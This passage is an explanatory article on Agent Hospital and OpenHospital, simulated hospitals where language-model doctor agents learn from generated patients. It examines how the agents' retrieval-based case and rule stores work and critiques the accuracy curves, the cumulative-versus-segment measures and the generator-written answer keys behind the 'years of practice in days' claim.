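# Accuracy curves of AI doctors that treat simulated patients, and the claim of years of practice in days

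## How a doctor agent learns from simulated patients

A doctor agent is a program, built on a large language model, that plays the part of a physician by ordering tests, diagnosing diseases and choosing treatments. Some research groups let these programs practise on simulated patients. They claim that a program's accuracy rises with the number of patients it has treated, and that a few days of simulation are equivalent to years of medical practice.

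The best-known example is a simulated hospital at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) first described it in *Agent Hospital* in May 2024 and released a third version of the paper in January 2025. Their doctor agents treat tens of thousands of patients, and they write that human doctors may need several years to treat that many. To judge either claim, readers need to know what the program keeps from each patient it "treats", and explaining that requires a few terms.

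### Basic terms

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a given piece of text. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers, often many billions of them. Training sets these numbers, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model. All the information the model uses to answer comes from its parameters or the prompt.

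An agent is a language model with added software that lets it act, see what happens and act again. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into the model, its context (the prompt and a memory) and the tools it can call. The model in a doctor agent is called its base model. In Agent Hospital this was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o or o1-preview, depending on the experiment.

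A memory of thousands of past cases is too long to include in every prompt, so the program searches it for the few items most similar to the current question and adds only those. This technique is called retrieval. *EvoClinician* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic agent, describes long-term memory with retrieval as a common mechanism in agents that adapt through experience.

Researchers need a held-out test, with cases the agent never practised on, to find out whether it has learned anything general. Without one, a good score may only show that the agent has the same case in its memory. Zhang (2026), in *MedEvoEval*, had a doctor agent build up its memory on a stream of 500 simulated outpatient cases and kept another 200 for testing. Li and colleagues made 20,000 patients per clinical department for practice and 200 for testing. A patients-treated curve plots accuracy against the number of patients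 the agent has processed.

The other benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Jin, Pan and colleagues collected them in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, and the US test set has 1,273 questions. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the diagnosis or the best treatment. In one, the patient has an overactive thyroid, a racing heart and a tremor. The options include propranolol, which relieves the symptoms, and methimazole, which acts on the cause and is the correct choice. Zhang points out that because the question supplies the whole case at the start, it reveals little about how a doctor agent would gather the evidence from a patient.

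### Agent Hospital and its patients

Agent Hospital looks like a video game. Li and colleagues built it with a map editor and a web-game framework, and took the idea from Smallville, an earlier simulated town populated by 25 language-model agents. The map has 16 areas, including a triage station, consultation rooms and a pharmacy. It has 42 doctor agents and four nurse agents. Language models play both the staff and the patients. To keep the simulation simple, staff never fall ill.

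A patient goes through eight kinds of event: disease onset, triage, registration, consultation, medical examination, diagnosis, medicine dispensary and convalescence. The paper's example is a 55-year-old patient agent named Kenneth Morgan, who wakes up with red, painful, blistered skin. At triage he describes his symptoms to a nurse agent, who refers him to dermatology, and a second nurse agent helps him register. The dermatologist agent listens to his symptoms and decides which examination he needs. Morgan returns with the test report and receives a diagnosis and a prescription. He picks up the medicine at the pharmacy and goes home to recover. If he is still ill after several days, he returns to the hospital and the cycle starts again.

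Much of the simulation doesn't affect what the doctor agent learns. It learns to make only three decisions: which examination to order, which disease to diagnose and which treatment plan to recommend. Li and colleagues do present the closed cycle as an advantage, because real doctors often never hear whether a treatment worked, while a simulated patient always reports back. But in their detailed account of the learning method, the agent learns from how its answers compare with the correct ones, and the patient's recovery at home isn't used.

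The hospital has 21 clinical departments, from cardiology to urology, which cover 339 diseases. Eleven other departments, such as anatomy and pharmacology, see no patients. Li and colleagues got the list of departments by having GPT-4 sort the test questions of MedQA by medical specialty. They later tested the doctor agents on the same exam, although the standard form of the method puts no MedQA training questions into the agents' memory.

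To create a patient agent, the generator first picks a disease, such as herpes zoster (shingles). A language model then writes the patient's name, gender and age, followed by the medical history, the symptoms and finally the examination reports. It bases these on a description of the disease that Li and colleagues took from the Baidu Health Encyclopedia, a Chinese reference site. The entry for COVID-19 lists symptoms such as fever, sore throat and loss of smell, along with typical blood values, the patchy shadows seen on a chest X-ray, and treatments by severity. Because shingles is more common in people over 50 and people who have had chickenpox are at risk, the model may make a shingles patient 55 and include chickenpox in the medical history. A quality control agent then checks the finished record against the medical knowledge base.

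In pilot experiments, a doctor agent appeared to need hundreds of generated patients for each disease, so Li and colleagues covered only common diseases. They followed a list on the Chinese medical website DXY and asked GPT-4 to add diseases where a department had too few.

Agent Hospital starts with a disease from a list, and a language model writes complaints to fit it. The correct diagnosis is therefore known from the start, whereas in a real clinic doctors start from the patient's complaints and sometimes never identify the disease. No simulated patient has a disease that isn't on the list. Researchers can in principle generate unlimited patients and choose the mix of ages, countries and diseases, but the doctor agent practises on patients whose symptoms, history and test results all come from one description of one disease.

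### MedAgent-Zero, one patient at a time

Li and colleagues' learning method, MedAgent-Zero, keeps two stores for each doctor agent. The medical case base holds questions the agent answered correctly, with their answers, and the experience base holds short written lessons from its mistakes.

The program first assembles a prompt with four parts: an instruction setting out the agent's role, the patient's information, a list of candidate answers, and anything useful the program finds in the two stores. The patient's information includes test results when the agent is making a diagnosis, but not when it is choosing an examination. The program can list candidates because a department has a limited number of tests and diseases, and the doctor agent may propose something else if nothing on the list fits. A diagnosis in Agent Hospital is therefore much closer to an exam question than to the consultations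 in Zhang, where the doctor agent starts with a brief complaint and learns each further fact only by asking the patient or ordering the right test.

Next comes retrieval. An encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, converts the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program has saved a vector for every question behind an item in the stores, and it compares the new vector $u$ with each saved vector $v$ by their cosine similarity:

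$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The program adds the few highest-scoring items from each store to the prompt. In tests on MedQA, Li and colleagues got the best results with three cases and four rules. Adding more cases made the answers worse, probably because the extra material was less relevant. The rules also go through a second filter, which checks whether they are helpful for the patient in question, since a rule can resemble the patient's case in wording without being useful for it.

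For Morgan, the search retrieves case 05872, in which a patient agent named Jason Huddleston had a similar history, symptoms and reports, and the correct diagnosis was shingles. It also retrieves a rule that people over 50 are likely to contract shingles. With both in the prompt, the doctor agent diagnoses Morgan with shingles and explains why.

In this example from the paper, the generator can make a shingles patient 55 because the knowledge base links the disease with people over 50. The rule that helps the doctor agent is that same fact, so the agent has "learned" something the generator put into its patients. That does no harm here, because the fact is also true of real people. But if the language model introduced a pattern of its own, such as describing every shingles patient's pain in the same phrase, the agent would learn that pattern just as readily.

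The program now compares the answer with the generator's answer key. Shingles is correct, so the program adds the question and answer as a pair to the case library, for use with the next patient who has a blistering rash. Li and colleagues prefer a separate library for each kind of decision, because a question about which test to order helps little with a diagnosis.

Suppose instead that the doctor agent had answered contact dermatitis. It would then see the correct answer next to its own and have to write a general rule that would prevent the mistake, perhaps that a painful, blistering rash in an older patient suggests shingles. In the first version of the method, the program tests the rule before adding it to the rule base by asking the failed question again with the rule in the prompt. It keeps the rule if the doctor agent now answers correctly and discards it otherwise. The third version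 repeats this description in its main text, and its appendix adds a wider check, in which the doctor agent applies the rule to question-and-answer pairs drawn from cases in medical documents, and a rule that leads to a wrong diagnosis is discarded.

The wider check is a real improvement because the doctor agent sees the correct answer when it writes its rule, which makes asking the same question again a weak test. A rule that amounted to "for a patient like this one, answer shingles" would pass. Questions from medical documents at least test whether the rule makes the agent's other answers worse.

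Li and colleagues also found that differences in the rules' format biased retrieval, so they had all the rules rewritten to match a few hand-picked examples, then put them through the check again. Many mistakes never produce a rule. Over a run of 50,000 patients in the respiratory department, there were always fewer accepted rules than wrong answers, and new rules became rarer as the run went on. Choosing examinations yielded more rules from fewer errors than diagnosis did, which Li and colleagues attribute to diagnosis being harder to reflect on.

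In the simulation's story, doctor agents also learn by reading medical books outside working hours. In practice, a language model turns medical documents into multiple-choice questions, in the same format as the questions about patients, and these also go into the case library. Doctor agents in the 11 departments without patients learn only this way. An experienced doctor agent's case library can therefore contain many exam-style questions that didn't come from simulated patients, which makes it harder to credit the patients with its performance on an exam.

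### The meaning of "Zero"

The name refers to AlphaGo Zero, the program that mastered the board game Go without studying human games. Li and colleagues explain that "Zero" means no manually labelled data. In machine learning, a label is the correct answer attached to a training example, and in medicine, supplying one usually takes an expert's time. Nobody had to write down the right diagnosis for each simulated patient, which saves a great deal of labour.

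The doctor agent is still told the right answer. Every patient comes with a correct diagnosis, because the generator began with it, and the paper refers to "ground-truth" decisions that the agent has to match. A machine attached these labels, and the whole method depends on them. Without them, the program could not tell which cases belong in the library and which call for a rule.

The training also relies on human work. People wrote the encyclopedia entries and the list of common diseases, and they picked the examples that the rules have to match. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), an outside summary of the project, mentions that people also checked the patient records, whereas the third version of *Agent Hospital* gives that job to the quality control agent.

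The method resembles AlphaGo Zero less than its name suggests. The rules of Go determine who won, so a program that plays against itself gets a correct result for every game. In Agent Hospital, the grading of a diagnosis is only as accurate as the language model's description of the disease. If that description is wrong or one-sided, the doctor agent is consistently graded incorrectly, and the system has few ways to detect the error. The quality control agent consults the same knowledge base that the generator used. Only the third version's check against medical documents uses material from outside the generated patients, and it applies to the doctor agent's rules, not to the patients.

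Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) discuss this hazard in general in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of medical agents. They warn that an agent that produces its own training signal can amplify its errors as easily as correct them. They worry mainly about models that retrain on their own output and gradually lose their knowledge of rare diseases, which hardly changes average accuracy. Agent Hospital is less exposed to this because its doctor agents do not produce the correct answers they are checked against, and no model is retrained. But the agents do write their own rules, and rare diseases are largely absent from the start because Li and colleagues chose common ones.

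### A fixed model and two growing stores

The base model never changes in MedAgent-Zero. Li and colleagues used commercial models and kept them frozen both during practice and during testing, a limitation that they list among those they hope to overcome. The whole procedure fits into a few lines. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the base model, and let $C_t$ and $R_t$ be the case library and the rule base when patient $t$ arrives. The patient's question is $q_t$ and the correct answer is $y_t$. The doctor agent's answer is then

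$$a_t = f_\theta\big(q_t,\ \mathrm{top}_n(C_t, q_t),\ \mathrm{top}_k(R_t, q_t)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{top}_n$ and $\mathrm{top}_k$ pick out the most similar items. If $a_t = y_t$, the case library grows:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \cup \{(q_t, y_t)\}$$

If the answer is wrong and a new rule $r$ passes the check, the rule base grows:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t \cup \{r\}$$

The symbol $\theta$ has no index $t$, because no step of the procedure touches it.

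So the "experience" of a doctor agent that has treated 20,000 patients is text in two stores. Deleting the stores would make the agent a beginner again. A second agent with the same base model would be as experienced as the first if it received a copy of them, even though it had never treated anyone. Of the thousands of stored items, only the handful retrieved for a new patient can affect the agent's answer.

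The literature calls this process evolution, a word that can suggest a deeper change than actually occurs. Gao and colleagues deliberately define self-evolution broadly. An agent qualifies if it uses its own experience or feedback to change its parameters, context, tools or architecture, with a lasting effect and the aim of performing better later, so a growing memory is enough. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an agent's parameters from the scaffold around them, which consists of the prompt, memory, tools and control logic. In their terms, MedAgent-Zero changes only the memory. They consider memory probably the most mature form of self-evolution in medicine. They also see practical advantages in it, because changes to the scaffold are fast and reversible, while further training is slow and can make a model forget what it knew.

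Adding text to a prompt may improve an agent only to a limited extent. *EvoClinician* cautions that memory methods help an agent reuse information but do not always change its behaviour in a stable way, because a fixed prompt still governs most of what it does. A stored case can lead the model to consider shingles, but it cannot make the model better at weighing evidence in a patient who resembles nothing in the library.

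Freezing the model makes it easier to interpret a curve plotted against patients treated. The base model's existing knowledge of medicine, which is considerable, sets the starting point, and any lasting rise after that should come from what retrieval adds to the prompt. However, the model runs on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI can alter it. Li and colleagues noticed a slight change in the pace at which rules accumulated at around 30,000 patients, and after checking their data they suspected an OpenAI update.

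## Accuracy on simulated patients: what was plotted and where it flattens

The first and third versions of Li and colleagues' paper include accuracy curves for simulated patients, with the third on a much larger scale. Accuracy rises a long way in both. The point where the curves flatten is harder to establish because some plot the agent's accuracy on its latest patients, others plot its average over every patient so far, and the text doesn't specify which measure the longest curve uses.

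### Eight respiratory diseases

The first version covered one department. Li and colleagues took eight diseases from a textbook on infectious diseases: COVID-19, influenza A and B, the common cold, asthma, chronic bronchitis, acute rhinitis (inflammation of the nose) and infection with mycoplasma bacteria. A language model generated 10,000 practice patients and 500 test patients. The patients were spread almost evenly across the diseases, and a third of the cases of each disease were mild, a third moderate and a third severe. The doctor agent ran on GPT-3.5 and started with both its stores empty.

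The agent answered three multiple-choice questions about each patient. From the symptoms, it had to pick one examination out of 16, and any examination on the patient's list of suitable ones was correct. After seeing the results, it picked one of the eight diseases. Finally, it chose between treatment plans for a mild, a moderate and a severe case, so this question tested its judgment of severity. If the diagnosis was wrong, the treatment was marked wrong too. Random guessing would get one diagnosis in eight and one treatment in 24 right.

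Before any practice, the agent scored below 40% on all three tasks. Li and colleagues then retested it on the same 500 patients after every 100 practice patients. Accuracy rose quickly at first. It kept rising for diagnosis and treatment, with some fluctuation, but was more erratic for test selection. The highest accuracies were 88% for test selection, 95.6% for diagnosis and 77.6% for treatment.

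These numbers are the highest points on curves with about 100 measurements each, and the three maxima may come from different moments in the run. The Decoder's *Agent Hospital lets medical AI learn by treating thousands of sim patients* reported them as the accuracy the agent achieved after training. Taking the highest point on a fluctuating curve overstates the accuracy. If the agent's accuracy had settled at a steady level and the measurements scattered randomly around it with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the highest of 100 measurements would be, on average, nearly four points above the true level. The actual bias is probably smaller, because only the later measurements are likely to include the maximum, and neighbouring ones share most of their stored cases and all of their test patients. Reporting the last measurement, or an average of the last ten, would have avoided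 the problem.

The left end of a curve can also be misleading. Among the first 100 practice patients, 11 had asthma, and the agent diagnosed all 11 correctly. Li and colleagues suspect that the model was simply inclined to answer "asthma", and its accuracy on asthma patients fell to a more typical level as it saw more of them. Influenza B remained the hardest disease on all three tasks.

The patient records must contain information that distinguishes influenza A from influenza B. The two look alike at the bedside, and doctors need a laboratory test to separate them. An agent that guessed between them and made no other mistakes would diagnose 87.5% of the patients correctly. The agent reached 95.6%, so it was usually telling them apart. Either the test results identified the virus, or the generated records for the two diseases differed in some other way that the agent detected.

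### From one department to 21

The third version has 21 clinical departments, each with about 16 diseases. Li and colleagues tested the doctor agents on 200 held-out patients per department, before and after practice on up to 20,000 others. Average diagnostic accuracy rose from 76.98% to 95.31%, and accuracy in test selection rose from 66.14% to 98.76%.

Every department improved on both tasks, though from very different starting points:

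| Department | Diagnosis before | Diagnosis after | Test selection before | Test selection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 68.0% | 93.5% | 52.5% | 96.0% |
| Gastroenterology | 69.0% | 98.5% | 39.0% | 98.0% |
| Hematology | 92.0% | 100.0% | 88.5% | 99.5% |
| Immunology | 67.5% | 87.5% | 71.5% | 100.0% |
| Neurology | 74.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Psychiatry | 78.0% | 97.5% | 23.5% | 99.5% |
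| Respiratory | 63.5% | 92.0% | 61.0% | 97.0% |
| Urology | 64.5% | 95.5% | 59.0% | 100.0% |

With 200 test patients, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about three points, so small differences between departments mean little. Most of the gains are far too large for chance to explain. Results for single diseases, some of which Li and colleagues highlight, are less reliable. In cardiology, the agent's accuracy on rheumatic heart disease rose from 9% to 82%. If a department's 200 test patients are spread over 16 or so diseases, each disease has about a dozen, and 9% and 82% match one and nine correct answers out of 11. The agent very probably did improve on this disease, but 11 patients are too few to justify such precise percentages. For most departments, the chart of individual diseases also shows only the five with the largest gains. Some of those are bound to be diseases on which the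 agent was unlucky the first time or lucky the second.

Starting accuracy also differed between versions of the paper. In the first version, GPT-3.5 diagnosed fewer than 40% of respiratory patients correctly, with eight diseases to choose from. In the third, the respiratory agent got 63.5% before any practice, probably with a longer list of diseases. The higher start probably came from patients who were easier to tell apart or from clearer prompts. A better base model is unlikely to be the main reason, because the third version names GPT-3.5 as the starting model in its cardiology example. A low start leaves room for a large gain, so how much an agent appears to learn depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the first test.

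### The long respiratory run

The results for the 21 departments compare accuracy before and after practice. The third version plots three curves that show how accuracy changed in between. The longest follows the respiratory agent over 50,000 patients. Its accuracy starts at about 66%, rises steeply over the first 10,000 patients and then rises more slowly. Li and colleagues call the later improvement steady. They observed similar curves in other departments and limited practice there to 20,000 patients to save money.

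The other two curves, for cardiology and nephrology (kidney medicine), run to 20,000 patients. Accuracy rises fast over the first 2,000, and by the end it is above 90% for both diagnosis and test selection. Li and colleagues put the total improvement at nearly 25%. On the held-out test, test selection in cardiology improved much more, by 43.5 points. The difference probably arises because the first point of each curve averages over patients the agent was already learning from, so the curve starts above an untrained agent's accuracy.

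The cardiology curve also dips markedly between 12,000 and 14,000 patients. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent had added some unhelpful rules to its rule base. That is plausible, since a bad rule stays in the rule base and the program can retrieve it for every similar patient. But a change in the mix of patients or in OpenAI's model could produce the same dip. Deleting the rules added in that period and rerunning the same patients would have tested the explanation.

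The chart of accumulated errors and rules by Li and colleagues bends near 30,000 patients. If they are right that an OpenAI update caused the bend, two base models produced the respiratory curve, one before that point and one after. Any gain over the last 20,000 patients could then come from the update, the stored cases, or both. Testing an agent with no stored cases or rules on the same dates would separate the two effects.

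### Cumulative and segment accuracy

Cumulative accuracy is the share of correct answers over all patients so far. Segment accuracy covers only the latest block of patients, which in the third version means the last 1,000. The choice of measure largely determines where a curve appears to flatten.

Consider an invented agent that gets 66% of its first 1,000 patients right. It then improves to 90% overnight and never improves again. After $n$ patients, with $n$ at least 1,000, its cumulative accuracy is

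$$C(n) = \frac{0.66 \times 1000 + 0.90 \times (n - 1000)}{n} = 0.90 - \frac{240}{n}$$

If the agent had been 90% accurate from the start, it would have got 240 more patients right. Those early mistakes stay in the average, and their weight shrinks only as the number of patients grows.

| Patients treated | Segment accuracy | Cumulative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66% | 66% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 78% |
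| 10,000 | 90% | 87.6% |
| 50,000 | 90% | 89.5% |

This agent learned nothing from its last 49,000 patients, but a plot of its cumulative accuracy makes it look as if it kept learning. The curve climbs steeply until about 10,000 patients, then rises slowly and steadily.

Cumulative accuracy also understates recent drops. If an agent has been right on 92% of 12,000 patients and its accuracy then drops to 82% for the next 2,000, its cumulative accuracy falls only to 90.6%. So the marked dip in cardiology was probably in the segment accuracy.

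Two points on a cumulative curve are enough to recover the accuracy between them. If the curve reads $C(m)$ after $m$ patients and $C(n)$ after $n$, the accuracy on the patients in between is

$$S(m,n) = \frac{n\,C(n) - m\,C(m)}{n - m}$$

For the invented agent, the curve implies 8,760 correct answers after 10,000 patients and 44,760 after 50,000. That makes 36,000 correct answers out of 40,000, or 90%. Readers can only do this if they know that the curve is cumulative, and Agent Hospital's published results use several measures:

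| Published result | Patients | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| First version, practice curves to 10,000 patients | Practice | Cumulative accuracy |
| First version, test curves to 10,000 patients | 500 held-out | Accuracy on all 500, after every 100 practice patients |
| Third version, respiratory curve to 50,000 patients | Not stated | Not stated |
| Third version, cardiology and nephrology curves to 20,000 patients | Practice | Cumulative accuracy and segment accuracy |
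| Third version, all 21 departments | 200 held-out per department | Accuracy before and after practice, with no curve |

The best values of 88%, 95.6% and 77.6% very likely come from the test curves of the first version, since they correspond to whole numbers of patients out of 500 (440, 478 and 388). Some doubt remains because Li and colleagues report them directly after a remark about cumulative accuracy.

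The respiratory curve is hard to interpret. It rises steeply up to 10,000 patients and slowly afterwards, like the invented agent's cumulative curve, whereas the cardiology and nephrology curves stopped rising steeply after about 2,000. If the respiratory curve plots cumulative accuracy, the agent may have done most of its learning well before 10,000 patients, and some or all of the "steady" improvement up to 50,000 may come from its early errors counting for less as the number of patients grows. If it plots segment or held-out accuracy, the improvement is real. Respiratory diseases may also take longer to learn, since the agent's initial diagnostic accuracy was lower there than in any other department.

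The chart of accumulated errors for the same 50,000 respiratory patients allows a rough check. Its vertical axis ends at 2,000, so if the chart counts every error, the agent's cumulative accuracy was at least 96%. But on the held-out test, after 20,000 patients, the respiratory agent diagnosed only 92% correctly. An 8% error rate would produce 1,600 errors in the first 20,000 patients, even ignoring the much higher error rate at the start, leaving at most 400 for the remaining 30,000. A test on 200 patients has a margin of error of nearly four points at this accuracy, so the two results may just be compatible. The practice patients may also have been easier than the test patients.

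The clearest evidence on where accuracy flattens is therefore the segment accuracy in cardiology and nephrology. Although it comes from practice patients, it is a fair measure of progress as long as each patient is new, because the agent answers before it sees the correct diagnosis. Li and colleagues report that segment accuracy kept rising throughout, but rapidly only for the first 2,000 or so patients, which is about 125 per disease if a department has 16 diseases. The other 18,000 patients brought much smaller gains. Accuracy was already above 90%, which left little room for improvement on these patients.

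### One source for the patients and the answers

The same generator produced Agent Hospital's practice patients, held-out patients and answer key. An agent can do well on such a test by learning medicine, but also by learning how this generator writes about each disease.

The number of patients makes the second route easy. With 20,000 practice patients and about 16 diseases, a department has some 1,250 patients per disease, all written from that disease's encyclopedia entry. For a test patient with shingles, the case library may contain a thousand earlier shingles patients. If most of the retrieved cases had shingles, the doctor agent needs little medical judgement to give the right answer. A useful comparison would be a program that copies the diagnosis of the most similar stored case without using a language model. If it also reached 90%, the curve would mostly reflect how alike the generated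 patients are.

The first version of the paper has two examples in which the answer key contradicts ordinary medicine. One is a complete patient record, printed in the appendix as a sample of the generator's output, that gives the diagnosis as a severe common cold. The patient has a high fever, difficulty breathing and a complete loss of smell and taste. A scan shows ground-glass opacities (hazy patches) in both lungs, and a nucleic acid test is positive for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. These findings closely match the simulation's own description of COVID-19.

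The design of the practice set may explain this. Li and colleagues wanted equal numbers of mild, moderate and severe patients for each disease, so the generator had to produce 418 practice patients with a severe common cold, which hardly exists in real life. To make a cold severe, it seems to have used findings from a more dangerous disease. A doctor agent that saw the positive virus test and answered COVID-19 would be marked wrong and would have to write a rule to avoid the "mistake" next time. Li and colleagues mention manual checks of the data in this version but concede that the records may still differ from real ones.

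In the other example, presented as a success, a patient has had an uncomfortable throat, a dry cough and a dry mouth for two weeks. The agent diagnoses chronic bronchitis, which matches the answer key. Doctors usually reserve that diagnosis for a cough that brings up phlegm and lasts at least three months a year, two years in a row. The agent had learned how this generator uses the term from its stored cases and rules. All three cases it retrieved had the diagnosis chronic bronchitis, and it had a rule from an earlier error that a similar patient, whom it had diagnosed with a cold, really had chronic bronchitis.

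Two examples are too few to show how common flawed records are. The third version also uses a different source of disease descriptions and a quality control agent, which may have caught the worst cases. But a flawed record doesn't necessarily lower an agent's score. If the generator makes the same mistake in both the practice and test patients, an agent that learns the mistake will look more accurate.

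#### The psychiatry result

The largest gain in the third version is in choosing examinations for psychiatry patients. Before practice, the agent chose a correct examination for 47 of 200 test patients, the worst result in any department. After practice, it did so for 199. Its diagnostic accuracy in psychiatry was already 78% before practice.

The percentages alone can't show whether the agent learned psychiatry in between or learned what the answer key contains, so what follows is inference. A model that can identify most psychiatric disorders probably also knows roughly how psychiatrists examine patients. Psychiatric diagnosis relies mainly on talking to the patient, and no blood test or scan confirms schizophrenia or a phobia. The "correct" examination therefore depends heavily on what the encyclopedia entry for the disorder lists, which might be a questionnaire, a brain scan, or a blood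 test to rule out physical causes. An untrained agent can't know which of these the key contains, but a few similar cases from the library are enough to reveal it.

More generously, GPT-3.5 may have started by ordering unsuitable examinations, such as blood tests for everyone, and learned through practice to order a psychological assessment instead. That would be a medical improvement. Reading the agent's 153 initial errors would show which explanation is right. So would asking a few psychiatrists to choose examinations for the same patients without seeing the answer key. If they agreed with the key no more often than the untrained agent did, the 99.5% accuracy would be weak evidence of skill in psychiatry.

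The psychiatric diseases with the largest gains include schizophrenia, delusional disorder and "auditory hallucination". Hearing voices is usually a symptom, and a common one in schizophrenia. To score well on diagnosis, the agent has to know when the generator treats it as a separate disease, which a psychiatry textbook wouldn't teach.

Psychiatry is an extreme case of a wider pattern. On average, untrained agents were worse at choosing tests than at diagnosing (66% against 77%), while trained agents were better at choosing tests (99% against 95%). Li and colleagues interpret the smaller gain in diagnosis to mean that diagnosis is the harder task, as it is in real clinics. The results fit another interpretation at least as well, which is that each disease comes with a short, fixed list of acceptable examinations. Choosing tests would then be hard for an agent until it had seen the lists,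 and nearly trivial afterward. Agents in seven departments reached 100% in test selection. Real doctors often disagree about which test to order first, so perfect scores suggest that the answer key is very regular.

Learning conventions has some value. A doctor who joins a new hospital also has to learn which tests it orders and what it calls things. But this knowledge stops being useful when the doctor moves to a hospital with other conventions, and the simulation never tests the agent in a different hospital.

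The direct remedy is to test the agent on patients from another source, such as real records or a second generator that works from different descriptions. Researchers have also tried to make the simulated patients more varied. Zhu and colleagues describe SynthAgent, which gives patient agents personalities, social circumstances and additional illnesses to make them more like real patients. In EvoPatient, another system in their survey, the patients become more complex as the doctor agent improves. That should keep the agent from running out of things to learn, but it also makes a curve of accuracy against patients treated harder to interpret, because steady accuracy on increasingly hard patients would be a form of progress.

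### OpenHospital

In March 2026, Liu, Ding and colleagues published *OpenHospital*, a more demanding simulation. They criticise most earlier simulations for using textbook cases with clear symptoms and easy diagnoses. Their knowledge base has 583 diseases and 467 pairs of diseases that occur together, across 19 departments. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 used it to write 12,000 patient records. About 10,800 of these were for practice, in 22 batches of roughly 500.

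The 38 doctor agents, two per department, run on a different model, Qwen3-Next. They must question the patient agents, who reveal a fact only when asked, and they can consult colleagues in other departments. After each case, the doctor agent compares its decisions with the correct ones and writes down what it should have done differently. A diagnosis earns a point only if it matches the one in the record.

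The agents' diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.11% to 57.34% over the 22 batches. The share of their examinations that were on the patient's standard list rose from 45.05% to 61.31%. Unnecessary tests lower this share but don't affect Agent Hospital's measure, because there the agent picks a single examination. Scores for treatment plans, which a language model rated for safety, effectiveness and fit with the patient, rose only from 58.49% to 61.52%.

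Liu and colleagues plot these results "across training batches", which suggests that the results come from the practice patients and that each point averages one batch. If so, the curve would show segment accuracy, and early errors would not lower its later points as they would in a cumulative average. Liu and colleagues also set aside about 1,200 records for testing but report no separate result for them.

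One of their case studies complicates this reading because it uses the same patient, who has a throat infection, twice. In batch 1 the agent orders several irrelevant tests and diagnoses gonorrhoea of the throat. In batch 22, the last, it orders more suitable tests and correctly diagnoses a viral infection. The comparison is fair if the patient came from the test records. But if the patient belonged to the practice set, the agent may have seen the correct answer after its first attempt, and its later success would show little more than that it remembered the answer. Liu and colleagues don't make clear which set the patient came from, or whether they repeated other patients.

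If each batch contained new patients, the gain in diagnostic accuracy is probably real. With 500 patients per batch, chance can easily move a single score by four points and the difference between two batches by about six. The nine-point rise is larger than that, but the true gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. Fitting a line through all 22 batches would narrow that range.

The gain is about half of Agent Hospital's average of 18 points in diagnosis, and the agents are still wrong on more than four patients in ten. One plausible reason is that they have fewer similar patients to learn from. OpenHospital's 10,800 practice records would provide about ten for each disease or pair of diseases if they were spread evenly, compared with some 1,250 per disease in Agent Hospital. A doctor agent in OpenHospital will therefore often meet a patient unlike any of its earlier cases. The agents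 also have to find the relevant facts by asking, so a poor question can lead to a wrong diagnosis even if they know the disease well. The two simulations differ in many respects, including the base model and the form of the stored lessons, so the scores alone can't show how much each difference matters.

In OpenHospital, too, a single model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the practice patients, the test patients and the correct diagnoses. The doctor agents used a different model. That is an improvement on the first version of Agent Hospital, in which GPT-3.5 both wrote and treated the patients, because a doctor agent may find it easier to interpret text written by its own model. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-5.2, a model from another company, rate the records for medical consistency, including whether the symptoms fit the diagnosis. The average was 4.4 out of 5. This kind of check might well catch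 a record that gives a COVID-19 patient the diagnosis of a common cold. But even with an average that high, hundreds of the 12,000 records could be flawed, and a doctor agent would learn the wrong lesson from each flawed record in the practice set.

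## Accuracy on medical exam questions: how much the simulated patients add

MedQA consists of questions that people wrote for medical exams, so a doctor agent can't score well on it just by learning patterns in Agent Hospital's generated patients. If treating simulated patients raises an agent's MedQA score, the agent has learned something that holds outside the simulation. Li and colleagues report such a rise in the first and third versions of their paper. They call the exam a test in the "real world", although exam writers also invent the patients in their questions.

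### The curve from the first version

The first version tested the respiratory agent on 72 questions about respiratory diseases, which GPT-3.5 had picked from the 1,273 in the US test set. Li and colleagues tested the agent before it had treated anyone and again after every 2,000 simulated patients, once with GPT-4 as the base model and once with GPT-3.5. They give percentages, which convert to these numbers of correct answers:

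| Patients treated | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 (86.1%) | 53 (73.6%) |
| 2,000 | 66 (91.7%) | 57 (79.2%) |
| 4,000 | 64 (88.9%) | 56 (77.8%) |
| 6,000 | 65 (90.3%) | 59 (81.9%) |
| 8,000 | 67 (93.1%) | 61 (84.7%) |

GPT-4 answered five more questions correctly at the end of the run than at the start, and GPT-3.5 answered eight more. Both gained four correct answers over the first 2,000 patients, then their scores fell and recovered. Each question is worth 1.4 percentage points, so GPT-4's fall from 91.7% to 88.9% is two more wrong answers.

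### Reading and treating patients

The curve plots accuracy against patients treated, but the agent also drew on other sources of experience. For the exam, its case library held questions that a language model had written from medical documents, and only its rule base came from mistakes with simulated patients.

Li and colleagues also tested the agent with only the case library and nothing learned from patients. It got 66 questions right with GPT-4 and 59 with GPT-3.5. The rules from 8,000 patients therefore added one correct answer with GPT-4 and two with GPT-3.5. The library accounts for the rest of the gain, which was four more correct answers with GPT-4 and six more with GPT-3.5.

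That split assumes that the agent had no library at zero patients, which is an inference from matching scores. Li and colleagues compare their method with chain of thought, which instructs the model to reason step by step before answering. Chain of thought got 62 and 53 questions right, exactly the agent's scores at zero patients. If the agent had already had the library, it should have scored close to 66 and 59. The steep rise over the first 2,000 patients therefore probably includes the effect of adding the library.

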